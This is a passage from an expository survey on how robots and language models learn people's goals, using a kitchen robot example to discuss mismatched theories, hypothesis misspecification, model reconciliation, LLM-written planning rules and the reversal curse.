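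Williams writes about people, but the goals designers give a robot play a similar role to motives. Instructo-Soar acted on the news about explosives because it already had the default goal of "maintaining happiness". Similarly, the kitchen robot acts on what it believes about the parent's wishes only if it already has the goal of doing what the parent prefers. Protecting the baby is then a means to that goal, and the robot would stop if it came to believe the parent no longer cared. To make the baby's safety a goal in its own right, someone would have to change the robot's goals directly, by programming or training.

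### Where reasons stop

A person can often give a reason for wanting something, but the reason usually mentions something else that they want. Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. He might also say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but that chain of reasons ends too. Hume argues that these chains cannot go on forever, so people must want some things for their own sake.

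He does not consider a circular chain, in which someone wants to be healthy in order to work, to work in order to earn money, and to earn money in order to stay healthy. Such a circle might describe a person quite well, but it would not help a learner that knew nothing about these wants. Each link shows only that the person wants one thing if they want another, so the learner still needs to find out that the person wants at least one of them.

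In the kitchen, the parent can explain that the kettle might spill and burn the baby. If asked why that matters, the parent might add that burns hurt, but eventually the only reason left is that the parent does not want the baby to suffer. The robot cannot derive this preference from facts about kettles and burns, so the parent has to state it or the robot has to infer it from the parent's choices.

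A robot that infers goals from choices may misidentify the final goal in the chain. Suppose the robot guesses that the parent wants a quiet house and objects to burns because a burned baby screams. This explains the request for the flask just as well. But when the parent is out, the robot would see no objection to carrying an open kettle past the baby. The parent could correct it by saying that the baby's safety matters whether or not anyone hears the screams. The robot might also notice that the parent puts a guard on the stove before going out. If it assumes that the parent had a sensible purpose, a wish for quiet would not explain this.

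## When teacher and learner hold different theories

The robot that thought the parent wanted a quiet house could still derive the request for the flask without missing a step, but its derivation ended in a wish that the parent did not have. This can happen even if both theories are sensible, because the learner interprets the teacher's words using different rules, concepts and values from the teacher's. Sometimes the mismatch stops the derivation, which gives the learner a reason to ask. Other times the learner completes a wrong derivation, and neither side notices until a new situation comes up.

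### Four kinds of mismatch

The parent and the kitchen robot might differ over a rule, a concept, the meaning of a word or a value:

| Mismatch | Example | Effect on the derivation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot lacks a rule | It does not know that noise wakes babies | Stops, unless another rule completes it |
| The robot lacks a concept | It has no way to represent loudness | Stops, unless a concept it does have completes it |
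| The robot gives a word another meaning | The parent says "hot" and means spicy | Usually succeeds |
| The robot holds a different value | Its theory puts the rug first | Usually succeeds |

If the parent says not to give the baby the hot soup, the robot can derive this instruction from its rules about heat and burns. It then lets the soup cool and serves it, even though the parent was worried about the chilli.

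In the original scene, the baby was sitting on a rug. Suppose the robot's theory includes the parent's wish to protect the rug but nothing about burns. The robot can reason that the baby might knock over an open kettle and soak the rug, so it brings the flask as asked. If the baby were on a tiled floor, it would bring the kettle. A robot may also know the parent's values without sharing them. Its derivation is then correct, and the difference in values shows only in what it does.

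When the robot lacks a rule or a concept, whether it notices depends on the rest of its theory. If no other rule connects babies with kettles, it finds a gap. If it has a rule about burns, it can complete the derivation in a way the parent did not intend, and none of the symptoms that Rajamoney and DeJong list will appear. So giving a learner more true rules can make a mismatch harder to detect.

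### A kettle with a whistle

Suppose the kettle has a whistle on its spout, and its lid is loose, so the robot still classes it as open. The parent makes the same request as before: "Bring the flask, not the kettle, because the baby is in the room." This time the parent means that the whistle would wake the baby.

A robot that has a rule about burns but none about noise derives the request exactly as before. It learns to prefer closed vessels to open hot ones when a child is in the room. The parent gets the flask, so has no reason to correct the robot.

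The next day the parent wants soup. The robot can bring it in an open pan, which is silent, or in a closed soup machine with a noisy motor. The parent can put either one out of the baby's reach. If the parent's reason was burns, the machine is better, and if it was noise, the pan is better. The burn-only robot is wrongly certain that the parent wants the machine.

Now take a robot that has both rules. It gives the burn reading a probability of 0.7 and the noise reading 0.3, so it would also have brought the machine. But the parent gets up and takes the pan. The robot assumes that people choose what suits their reasons 90% of the time, so the choice had a probability of 0.9 if the reason was noise and 0.1 if it was burns. Bayes' rule gives:

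```
P(noise | pan) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1)
               = 0.27 / 0.34
               ≈ 0.79
```

One choice has reversed the robot's belief. If the parent takes the pan again the next day, the probability of noise rises to 0.97.

The burn-only robot sees the same choice and learns nothing from it. It started with a probability of 1 for burns, and Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged as long as the evidence is possible. The robot can only conclude that the parent made a mistake, which people do 10% of the time. If the parent takes the pan five days in a row, the robot has to conclude that the parent made five mistakes in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and it will still bring the machine on the sixth day.

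The robot with both readings does better, but its answer depends on its assumptions. If it assumed choices were only 60% reliable, the first pan would raise the probability of noise from 0.30 to just 0.39. It also assumes exactly one of its two readings is right, so if the parent took the pan because the machine is tedious to clean, the robot would still count that choice as evidence for noise.

### When no hypothesis fits

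The burn-only robot could at least have detected that its only explanation fitted badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for robots to do this. A robot's hypothesis space is the set of objectives it considers possible. Most methods find the hypothesis in that space that best fits a person's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues' method also checks whether any hypothesis fits well.

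The standard model of people who sometimes make mistakes uses a factor β to represent how reliable they are. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the objective. If β is large, the person almost always chooses the action with the lowest cost, and if β is 0, they act at random. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the objective, and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's model does not explain the person's actions.

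In the soup example, 90% reliability means odds of 9 to 1, so if the two options differ by one unit of utility, β is ln 9, or about 2.2. A burn-only robot would estimate β as 0 from five choices of the pan, because its best explanation would be that the parent chooses at random. The robot would still know nothing about noise, but it would have a reason to stop relying on the burn rule.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three features of a path, including its distance from the table and from the laptop. The result depended on what the people were trying to do:

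- **Keep the coffee away from the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right objective.
- **Keep the coffee away from their own bodies.** The robot had no such feature, and it had low confidence in every objective.
- **Do the same from a different starting position.** Some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From one of these, the robot became confident that the person wanted to protect the laptop.
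- **Keep the cup close to the table.** The robot had this feature, but people lowered the cup gradually, while the mathematically best path goes straight down and stays there. Single demonstrations therefore looked like poor attempts, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the objective clearly.

The laptop case is like the whistle case, except that the robot was missing a concept instead of a rule. It lacked the concept that mattered but had another that happened to fit. It avoided a confident mistake only because some people took a shorter path past the laptop, which kept its confidence low when it considered all the demonstrations together. As the table shows, low confidence does not always mean that a concept is missing, since people may just have acted in a way that the designers did not expect.

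In a second experiment, people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. The robot compares each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows:

```
β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))
```

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ is a weight on effort. Suppose the robot's model includes only height above the table, and a person pushes the arm to straighten a tilted cup. The push also lowers the arm a little, but a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far, so β is low and the robot mostly ignores the correction. If β were fixed, the robot would have concluded that the person wanted the cup closer to the table.

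Twelve new participants tried both versions. When they corrected something the robot could not represent, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to what they were trying to teach. When they corrected something it could represent, the two versions did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but their reports of whether it did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly between versions. This pattern makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong objective but does not learn the right one.

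Bobu and colleagues expect false explanations to become more common as hypothesis spaces grow, because a larger space is more likely to contain a hypothesis that fits the human's input. They suggest collecting more varied input, since eventually no single hypothesis will explain all the demonstrations, even if some hypothesis may explain each one.

### When the person lacks the concept

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that the teacher has a concept the teacher lacks. Suppose the soup machine has a silent setting that the parent has never noticed. If the robot assumes that the parent knows about the setting, it will no longer interpret the choice of the pan as a wish for quiet, and it may conclude that the parent dislikes the machine.

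*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery's courtyard only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but she thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the shortcut will conclude that she prefers fast food.

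Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers only the reward function R. Rane and colleagues have the observer infer R together with T′, the person's own simplified picture of how the world works:

```
P(R, T′ | path)  ∝  P(path | R, T′) × P(R, T′)
```

They also give an upper limit on how much worse the observer can do by ignoring T′. The limit is proportional to the difference between T′ and the real world, and to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. This factor is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so the limit is much higher when the observer plans far ahead, though the actual loss may be far below it.

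Both observers were tested on mazes in which a traveller heads for a pink or a yellow goal. Blue blocks stand in the way, and some have light-blue notches that a traveller can walk through. In the hardest case, the traveller preferred the pink goal but did not know about the notches, so it reached pink in only one of three mazes. The observer that inferred only rewards was confident that the traveller preferred yellow. The observer that also considered what the traveller knew correctly inferred pink.

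Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of them identified the preferred goal. In the hardest case, 70% did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People's judgments correlated more strongly with the observer that considered both (0.97) than with the other observer (0.76), although these correlations are based on only four cases.

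The instructions had told participants that some travellers do not notice the notches and may therefore think a goal is out of reach. The successful program also started with the notches as the one thing a traveller might overlook. The participants and the program therefore had the right alternative in their theory from the beginning, like the robot with two readings of the parent's request. The experiment shows that a learner can use such an alternative, but not that it would think of one on its own. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations contain countless features that people might not notice.

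In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and machines must align their concepts before they can align their values. The maze results support the slightly weaker claim that ignoring a person's concepts can lead to false conclusions about what the person values. They don't show that concepts must come first, because the successful observer worked out both at the same time.

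### Accurate teachers and similar teachers

Two people may know the same objects but disagree about which ones are alike. This matters when a teacher explains by example, because the student has to extend each example to similar cases. Suppose six objects, A to F, stand in a row. The first three are red inside and the others are blue, and the student guesses that an unopened object has the same colour as the nearest opened one.

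An accurate teacher who sees the objects in the order A B C D E F opens B and E. A student who sees them in the same order gets all six right. But a student who sees them in the order A D B E C F will take D for red and C for blue, and gets four right. A less accurate teacher who wrongly believes C is blue, but who shares the student's order, might open A and D. The student would then get five right, one more than the mismatched student got from the accurate teacher.

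*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) studied this with objects arranged on grids. The researchers varied the teacher's accuracy by giving it wrong labels, and varied how closely its grid matched the student's by moving objects on one of them. The teacher revealed one labelled object from each class, and the student labelled the rest. The researchers first simulated the students, then had machine teachers teach 480 people.

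Students generally did better when their grid resembled the teacher's. They did about as well with a teacher that made no errors but had an alignment score of 0.3 as with one that mislabelled 40% of the objects but had a score of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when each class filled a column of the grid. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people do not expect classes to form columns, since several participants labelled the objects in other patterns, such as tilings. If so, these people had their own theory of what a class looks like, and seeing one labelled object from each of six or seven classes did not change it.

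A teacher can also choose examples to suit the student's grid instead of its own. In simulations this worked very well for a single student, but the benefit fell quickly as the class grew, because the same examples had to serve students with different grids. The simulated students never changed how they saw the objects, whereas real students do, so the experiment may overstate how much a lasting mismatch matters. But a grid is a very simple theory, and people who disagree about a goal can differ in many more ways.

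### Modelling a student's faulty rules

To adapt to a student, a teacher has to work out the student's theory, often from wrong answers. Sleeman, Hirsh and colleagues (1990), in *Extending Domain Theories*, describe a tutoring program for school algebra, PIXIE, that does this with "mal-rules", which are incorrect rules that students apply as if they were correct. Two of them lead to wrong solutions of the same equation:

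```
3X + 5 = 23  →  3X = 23 − 5  →  X = 6       correct
3X + 5 = 23  →  3X = 23 + 5  →  X = 28/3    moves the 5 without changing its sign
3X + 5 = 23  →  8X = 23      →  X = 23/8    adds 3X and 5 to make 8X
```

PIXIE's theory contains correct rules and mal-rules, and the program looks for a combination of them that produces the student's answer. This resembles EBL, except that PIXIE derives a mistake. If it finds no derivation, its theory of the student is incomplete.

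Sleeman and colleagues built two programs to fill such gaps. MALGEN makes small changes to correct rules, such as leaving out the change of sign. INFER\* works forward from the equation and backward from the student's answer, and proposes a rule to join the two. For example, if a student solves 3X + 5 = 6 and gets X = −2, the program works backward to X + 8 = 6 and proposes that the student turned 3X + 5 into X + 8.

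Often more than one rule would fit a student's answer. When one student answered 1 to the equation 20X = 3(2X + 5), INFER\* found that the student might have reached 14X = 15 correctly and then subtracted 14 from 15 instead of dividing. It also found four stranger ways to get the same answer, and a person had to decide which were plausible.

A faulty rule can also go unnoticed because it happens to give the right answer. A student who subtracts instead of dividing will solve 2X = 4 correctly, since 4 − 2 and 4 ÷ 2 are both 2. The teacher needs an equation for which the two rules give different answers, just as the parent needed a choice between the pan and the machine.

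Sleeman and colleagues analysed 143 wrong answers from 23 students at two Scottish schools. PIXIE's existing rules could reproduce 60 of them. One of the researchers classified the errors in the other 83 answers, counting 87 because a few answers contained two. He attributed about 30 to arithmetic, 24 to guessing, six to copying and only 18 or 19 clearly to mal-rules that PIXIE lacked. The rest fell into a mixed category.

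So the burn-only robot had some reason to conclude that the parent had made a mistake. People do make mistakes, and many of these students' wrong answers did not come from a different theory. Repetition helps distinguish mistakes from differences in theory, and Sleeman and colleagues give more weight to a mal-rule that recurs. But they note that students do not always repeat the same errors.

### Changing as little as possible

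Once a teacher knows both theories, they can look for the explanation that would remove the disagreement. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues turned this into a search problem in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). A robot explains its plan to a person, and each has a model of the task that includes the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires and achieves. The plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the person's. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, and the aim is to find the smallest set that makes the plan the best one in that model too.

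Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. The person knows none of this and expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. It leaves out the need to lower the body, because the plan makes sense without that fact.

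However, the explanation may stop working when the person learns more about the robot. If they learn that it must also lower its body before moving, the plan looks wrong again, because they do not know that tucking the arm lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, which must keep working whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, it has two parts: moving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm lowers it.

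Short explanations can take a long time to find. In tests on a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanation contained only two or three of them. But ten differences can form 1,024 sets, and in a separate test of search times, searches with ten differences took between 48 seconds and almost two hours, compared with less than 20 seconds for three differences. In a delivery problem with five differences, the smallest explanation contained four or five, so the search shortened the explanation by at most one difference.

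A second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people explain things this way. In its first study, 22 people explained routes through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map. Those who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest sufficient explanation. In a second study, 27 people received explanations from a simulated robot, and in most cases they correctly judged whether its route was the best one. But the people explaining routes in the first study could see both maps side by side, while a teacher who wants to correct someone's theory usually can't see that theory alongside their own.

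Sometimes the listener has to give up a belief as well as gain one. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) treats an explanation as a pair of sets, one to add to the listener's beliefs and one to remove. Suppose the kitchen robot believes that a whistle would wake the baby but that this kettle does not whistle. To show it that the kettle would wake the baby, the parent has to replace the second belief with the belief that the kettle does whistle, because adding the new belief without removing the old one would make the robot's theory contradictory.

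Model reconciliation corrects a listener who disagrees with a choice, but not one who agrees with it for the wrong reason. In the whistle example, if the parent's plan is to choose the flask, the burn-only robot already agrees that the flask is better than the kettle. The method looks for the smallest explanation that makes the choice sensible to the listener, so it gives this robot no explanation. The parent could avoid this by explaining several choices at once, including the pan and the machine, but they would first have to suspect that the robot had misunderstood.

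### Teachers who predict the student's answers

A teacher who can predict where a student will go wrong may not need to know the student's whole theory. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, tested this with a larger language model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. The student answered yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, and the teacher could give it explanations for only a limited share of them.

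The teacher first saw a few examples of how the student had answered with and without help. For each new question, it then estimated the student's confidence in the correct answer in both cases, and ranked the questions by the difference:

```
expected benefit = confidence with explanation − confidence without
```

If an explanation would raise the student's confidence from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected benefit is 0.5. If it would raise the student's confidence only from 0.85 to 0.9, the expected benefit is 0.05, so the teacher should spend its effort elsewhere.

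The student answered 58% of the questions correctly on its own and 63% when the teacher explained every question. When the teacher explained only the 20% of questions with the highest expected benefit, accuracy rose by up to seven percentage points. Accuracy peaked at 71% when the teacher explained 40% of the questions. It fell beyond that point because the teacher was sometimes wrong and some of its explanations replaced the student's correct reasoning.

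These estimates were far from perfect. When Saha and colleagues used the student's real confidence instead of the teacher's estimate, the student's accuracy was 76% with explanations for 20% of the questions, and 81% at its best. This method gives an upper limit but isn't practical, because it requires trying each explanation on the student before deciding whether to give it. The teacher also used the correct answers to rank questions in these experiments. When it used its own answers instead, the gain from explaining 20% of the questions fell to about two points.

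Saha and colleagues also tried to tailor the explanations to the student by showing the teacher examples of explanations that had corrected the student's mistakes. This raised accuracy by about two points, and by 2.4 points in a further test with a stronger teacher, though that gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). So for these models, predicting when the student needed help was more useful than trying to tailor the help. A teacher that used the same kind of prediction to choose the questions where its explanations would help least, or mislead most, reduced the student's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

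### Finding out where the theories differ

To make any of these repairs, the teacher must know or guess where the learner's theory differs from their own. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) assume that the robot already has the person's model, but note that in practice the robot would have to learn it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, points out that this "mental model" is only what the explainer believes the listener thinks. It also notes that several explanations may tie for smallest, and that people do not find them equally useful.

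A teacher's model of the learner is also a theory, with its own gaps and errors. If the parent has never considered that the robot might be thinking about burns, they won't think to mention the whistle. The parent probably thought "Because the baby is in the room" was clear enough, since in their own theory the whistle was the only problem with the kettle.

The learner can help by asking questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a person asks why a plan does one thing rather than another, and the planner works out what would happen if it had to do the other. The question shows what the person expected, so the planner does not need a full model of them beforehand. In the kitchen, the robot could ask why the parent took the pan instead of the machine. The answer, "The machine is too loud", would give it the missing reason. But the robot has to consider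 the choice worth asking about, and the burn-only robot dismissed it as an error.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on how machines come to act on human values, describes value alignment as a two-way process that has to continue throughout a system's lifetime. The review does not test whether more dialogue would reveal hidden mismatches. The whistle example gives some reason to think that repeated contact helps, since the difference appeared only when the parent faced a new choice.

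The robot could also state the rule it has learned. If it told the parent, "I will keep open vessels with hot contents away from children," the parent might notice that the rule leaves out noise. This takes little effort and works even if the robot doesn't know another reading exists. It works less well when the two differ over the meaning of a word. If the robot said it would keep hot soup away from the baby, meaning soup at a high temperature, that would sound right to a parent who was thinking of chilli.

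## Language models' world knowledge as a domain theory

The burn-only robot went wrong because it had no rule about noise. A programmer writing its theory by hand would have needed to anticipate that rule, along with rules about smells, draughts and everything else that can bother a baby. A large language model learns to predict how text continues, and its training text probably includes many remarks about whistling kettles and sleeping babies. If the model can produce the missing rule when the robot needs it, nobody has to write it beforehand.

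### What the model has to supply

To infer a preference for the flask from "the baby is in the room", the robot needs terms such as "open" and "hot", rules such as the one about spills, and a premise that makes the baby's presence relevant. It also needs a way to chain them. In EBL, programmers wrote the terms and rules, and a theorem prover did the chaining. A language model can do both by writing out its reasoning in words, or it can supply only the terms and rules for a conventional program to chain.

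The two kinds of theory have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Theory written by programmers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One subject, and only the rules someone thought of | Most subjects that people write about |
| Explicitness | Anyone can read the rules | Numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules |
| Consistency | A contradiction can be traced to particular rules | Answers may change with the wording of the question |
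| Soundness | Every step follows from the rules | A step may look right and not follow |

Soundness concerns only the steps. A sound prover still reaches false conclusions if someone gives it false rules.

The earlier argument about deductive closure is hard to apply to a language model, because Cn(T) is defined only if T is a definite set of statements, and the model has no explicit rules. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) suggests a way around this by treating a model's knowledge as a list of simple statements, each true or false with some probability. Nobody can read the list, so the method asks the same question in many contexts and measures how consistent the answers are. The more consistent they are, the more strongly the model's knowledge supports the answer. A rule can then belong to the model's theory by degrees, whereas the stacking program either had the default weight for end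 tables or did not.

### Rules written for a prover

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, had language models write the rules and a Prolog program do the chaining. Their questions ask which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The method runs as follows:

1. For each of the two answers, the model writes an explanation as a series of if-then statements.
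2. GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI, translates these statements into Prolog rules and the conclusion into a query.
3. The Prolog program works backward from the conclusion and looks for a proof.

Suppose the question is whether a baby woke because a kettle whistled or because someone folded a towel. The model might write that whistling makes a loud noise and that loud noises wake babies. If it also writes that folding a towel moves the air, that moving air causes a draught, and that draughts wake babies, Prolog can prove both explanations.

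Something like this happened in the experiments with GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The models' rules led to a proof about as often for wrong answers as for right ones, so choosing an answer by whether it had a proof was correct only 51% to 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers, who served as the human judges, picked the better explanation at least 90% of the time.

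In EBL, a successful derivation was informative because the programmers had fixed the theory before the learner saw the example. Here the model writes its rules after it has the conclusion, so it can add any premise the proof lacks. This difficulty led Rosenbloom and Aasman to require a theory that generates only plausible explanations. A stronger model would presumably write more accurate rules, but it could still fit them to a given conclusion.

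Other features of the explanations were better clues to the right answer than the existence of a proof. Proofs for wrong answers were on average 6% longer and introduced 10% more new concepts. Explanations of wrong answers also contained more hedging words, such as "might", and hedging was the best single clue overall. When Dalal and colleagues combined five such measures, they picked the right answer 70% to 77% of the time. The models' explanations therefore contained some information about which rules were far-fetched, but the prover could not use it.

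### Planning models written from descriptions

A language model cannot tailor its rules to a conclusion if it writes them before anyone sets a task. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, used GPT-4 this way to write planning models in PDDL, a standard language for specifying what each action requires and what it changes. For example, a robot can put down a block only if it is holding one, and afterwards its hand is empty and the block is on the table.

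The process has four steps:

1. The researchers describe the setting and one action in ordinary English, with an example or two from another subject.
2. GPT-4 writes the action's requirements and effects. It invents the terms it needs, defines each in English, and can use them again for later actions.
3. After the last action, the whole process runs a second time with the full list of terms. On the first pass GPT-4 may overlook that a cupboard can be shut, for instance, because the term "openable" only appears once it reaches the action of opening furniture.
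4. A checking program reports errors of syntax. People read an English translation of the rules and point out factual errors, and GPT-4 makes the corrections.

The researchers tried this on 41 actions in three settings, including a household robot with one arm. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's rules, or about 1.4 per action, and more than 350 in GPT-3.5's. Only three of GPT-4's errors were in syntax, and the other 56 were factual. For example, its rules didn't account for something being stacked on top of the object to be picked up, and they stated that blended food both is and is not still in the blender. GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors after 59 messages from people.

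Guan and colleagues then compared three ways of using GPT-4 on 48 tasks:

| Who does the chaining | Household tasks solved | Delivery tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with the corrected rules used to check its plans | 48% | 33% |
| A conventional planner with the corrected rules | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 was much better at stating rules than at chaining them, though this may not hold for later models. The high scores in the last row also depended on people who could recognize wrong rules.

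When GPT-4 wrote down the requirements and effects of actions, some of its knowledge was left out. The conventional planner sometimes put a knife on a toaster while carrying out an unrelated task, because no rule forbade it. GPT-4's own plans rarely included such actions, so it apparently had some knowledge of what people would find odd in a kitchen. Nobody had asked for that knowledge, and it did not fit into a list of requirements and effects. A theory for learning people's goals would need a good deal of such knowledge.

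Later systems have automated more of the checking. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) gives the language model feedback from sample plans and from landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in any successful plan. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a test with 23 settings, in which a program runs the resulting plans to see whether they work. It does not claim that the written rules match the original ones, because several sets of rules can be valid for the same description. That is reasonable for planning, but a working plan is weak evidence about the theory behind it, since a flawed theory can still produce the right plan for some goals, as the burn-only robot's did before the parent wanted soup.

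In the household tests, the planner's few failures all came from mistakes in translating the person's goal into PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo and Chrpa, 2026) tested this step on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six models were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Some of the errors came from ambiguous wording, and others from things that the formal description of the game could not express. A planner cannot catch such errors, because a plan for the wrong goal can still be valid.

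### Inferring which features matter to a person

A planning model describes what actions do, but the robot also needs premises about what people want. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, used GPT-4 to supply these. In one of their demonstrations, a person steers a legged robot to a bin to throw away a can. When there is a shirt on the floor, the person steers the robot straight across it, but when there is a drill, the person steers around it. The instruction, "throw away the can", contains no reason for the difference.

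The program looks for pairs of demonstrations like this, in which the behaviour changes but the instruction does not explain why. It describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks which hidden preferences could explain the change and how probable each one is. If one preference is clearly the most probable, the program adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the person. GPT-4 then selects the objects in the scene that matter given that preference, and the robot learns from a version of the scene that contains only those objects.

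After the demonstrations with the drill and the shirt, the robot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of trousers, although it had seen neither in training. GPT-4 had supplied the general idea of avoiding electronics. This is close to how an EBL program generalizes from a single example, except that no programmer wrote the rule. GPT-4 can also name almost any feature, so this robot is much less likely to lack a concept, as the robot in Bobu and colleagues' coffee experiment did. Most failures instead occurred when the vision software could not describe an object it had detected.

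The measured gains were modest. In simulations with nine different preferences, such as avoiding hot objects or choosing ripe tomatoes, the method tended to do better than one that used the instruction alone, but the difference was statistically significant for only four. In a further study with 12 people, asking the person about preferences that GPT-4 could not be expected to guess, such as a favourite food, led to significantly better results than using the instruction alone.

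To decide when to ask, the program measures how evenly GPT-4 spreads its probabilities, using a quantity called entropy:

```
H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
```

Peng and colleagues have the program ask when H is at least 1.0, a threshold that suited their tasks. In the whistle example, the robot with both readings assigned a probability of 0.7 to burns and 0.3 to noise. H is only 0.88 even with base-2 logarithms, which give the larger value, so this robot would settle on burns without asking. A lower threshold would make it ask, but no threshold would help a robot whose list left out noise.

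### Learning a fact in one direction only

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, define deductive closure for a language model as coherence and completeness. A model is *coherent* if the statements it assigns high probability to are logically compatible. It is *complete* if, whenever it assigns high probability to P, and P implies Q, it also assigns high probability to Q.

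Completeness can fail in very simple cases. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up facts about celebrities who do not exist, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means that they continued its training on the new sentences. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but always in the same order, with either the name or the description first. Afterwards they asked about the facts in both orders:

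| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was given a description that had followed the name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Using a larger dataset did not change this, nor did adding other facts that appeared in both orders.

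*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not necessarily follow from "A is B". For example, dolphins are mammals, but most mammals are not dolphins. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each was meant to fit exactly one person, so if Daphne Barrington is the director of the film, then the director of the film is Daphne Barrington.

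Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time. When given the parent from the same pairs, it could name the famous child 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences were in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal personal information. But Llama models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children.

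The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. GPT-4 can then reverse the fact easily. In terms of the formula Cn(T + w), training and prompting add the same w, and the reversed statement follows either way, but the model infers it only when w is in the prompt.

### The same facts in training and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods more systematically by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. On the set of invented celebrities, the model chose the correct name almost every time when the whole dataset was in its prompt. After fine-tuning it almost never did, which is worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had come second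 in its training sentences.

They also tested longer inferences, using nonsense words so that the model could not rely on information from its earlier training. For example, given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave above-chance results, perhaps because simple word association would produce sentences similar to some of the correct conclusions. Putting the statements in the prompt worked much better.

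A larger test used 110 real categories of animals and objects, again with nonsense names, and fine-tuning produced some correct reversals. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may still reach "eagles are a type of bird" through other facts, such as that eagles have wings. Related knowledge can therefore make up for some of the missing deduction, and a model's everyday knowledge contains many such connections.

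The hardest questions in this test were the ones most like "Green blocks are explosive". The model learned only which larger category a new category belonged to, and had to work out everything that followed. For example, if gruds are abmes, and abmes are warm-blooded, then gruds are warm-blooded. Even putting the documents in the prompt helped little on these questions. The comparison with the blocks is not exact, because the connecting premises were also new to the model and scattered through a long prompt, whereas people who explain a goal mostly rely on familiar premises.

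Going by these results, a robot would probably do better if it kept the parent's remark as text and reread it before each decision than if it only trained on it. But the rules about burns and noise would still be in the robot's weights, and it would have to apply them to the remark.

### Training on consequences

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt, it can write the conclusion down and be trained on it. Deductive closure training does this. The model takes a starting statement and writes others that follow from it or contradict it. It then estimates how likely each statement is to be true and looks for the most probable combination that contains no contradiction. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the statements it has labeled true.

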